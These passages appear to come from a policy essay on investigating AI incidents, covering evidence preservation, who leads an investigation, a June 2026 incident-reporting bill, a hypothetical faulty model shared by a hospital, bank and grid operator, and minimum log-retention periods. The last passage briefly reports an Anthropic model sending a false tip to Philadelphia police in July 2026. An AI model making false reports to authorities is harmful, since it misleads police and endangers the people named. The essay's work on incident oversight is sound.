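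Investigators came into conflict over evidence after a fire at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people in April 2013. Federal agents investigating a possible crime controlled the site for weeks. The Chemical Safety Board's chairman complained that they had irreversibly altered it before his investigators could examine it properly, and the board never established what had started the fire. This conflict is easier to avoid with digital evidence, since police and safety investigators can each have an exact copy of a log. A faulty model is harder to share, because the supplier may be the only one with the computers to run it. The agreement would have to state who can order a test of the model and who can watch it.

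Rules that depend on consent are weak in the cases that need them most. When a case concerns the Coast Guard's own work, the NTSB can take it over on that ground only if the Coast Guard agrees, and a regulator with something to hide could refuse. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from June 2026, has a similar weakness. Under it, the Commerce Secretary "may" coordinate with other agencies in receiving, analysing and acting on reports, so a secretary could decide to keep the reports instead. A fixed rule, such as giving the lead to the sector with the most deaths, then the most injuries, then the largest losses, would sometimes put the wrong investigator in charge. But there would be a lead investigator from the first day, and the investigators could transfer the lead later if they all agreed.

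Under these rules, the healthcare investigator would take the lead when the patient died on Tuesday. On Wednesday the bank would name the same underlying model in its report, if the law required suppliers to disclose which model their products contain. The unit would then order the supplier to preserve its logs, its test records and the faulty version, and would warn the model's other customers to check their times. The grid operator might see the warning before Thursday's schedule went wrong. The healthcare regulator would supply its file on the triage tool and comment on the draft, but would not help decide whether its approval had contributed to the death.

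The unit should also be free to publish its technical findings if it disagrees with the lead investigator. Readers could then compare the two explanations, and neither body could delay the other's report. The unit and the sector teams would need to agree on a single set of recommendations for the supplier, or say openly where the needs of hospitals and banks conflict. The supplier would have to reply within a fixed period, as recipients of air safety recommendations in Europe do.

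An order to preserve evidence works only if someone notices the incident in time. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. A supplier that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left to preserve. The law would therefore have to set a minimum period for keeping logs, however governments divide the investigators' work. A longer period gives investigators more to examine, but suppliers would also hold more patients' records and bank customers' details, which a breach could expose.
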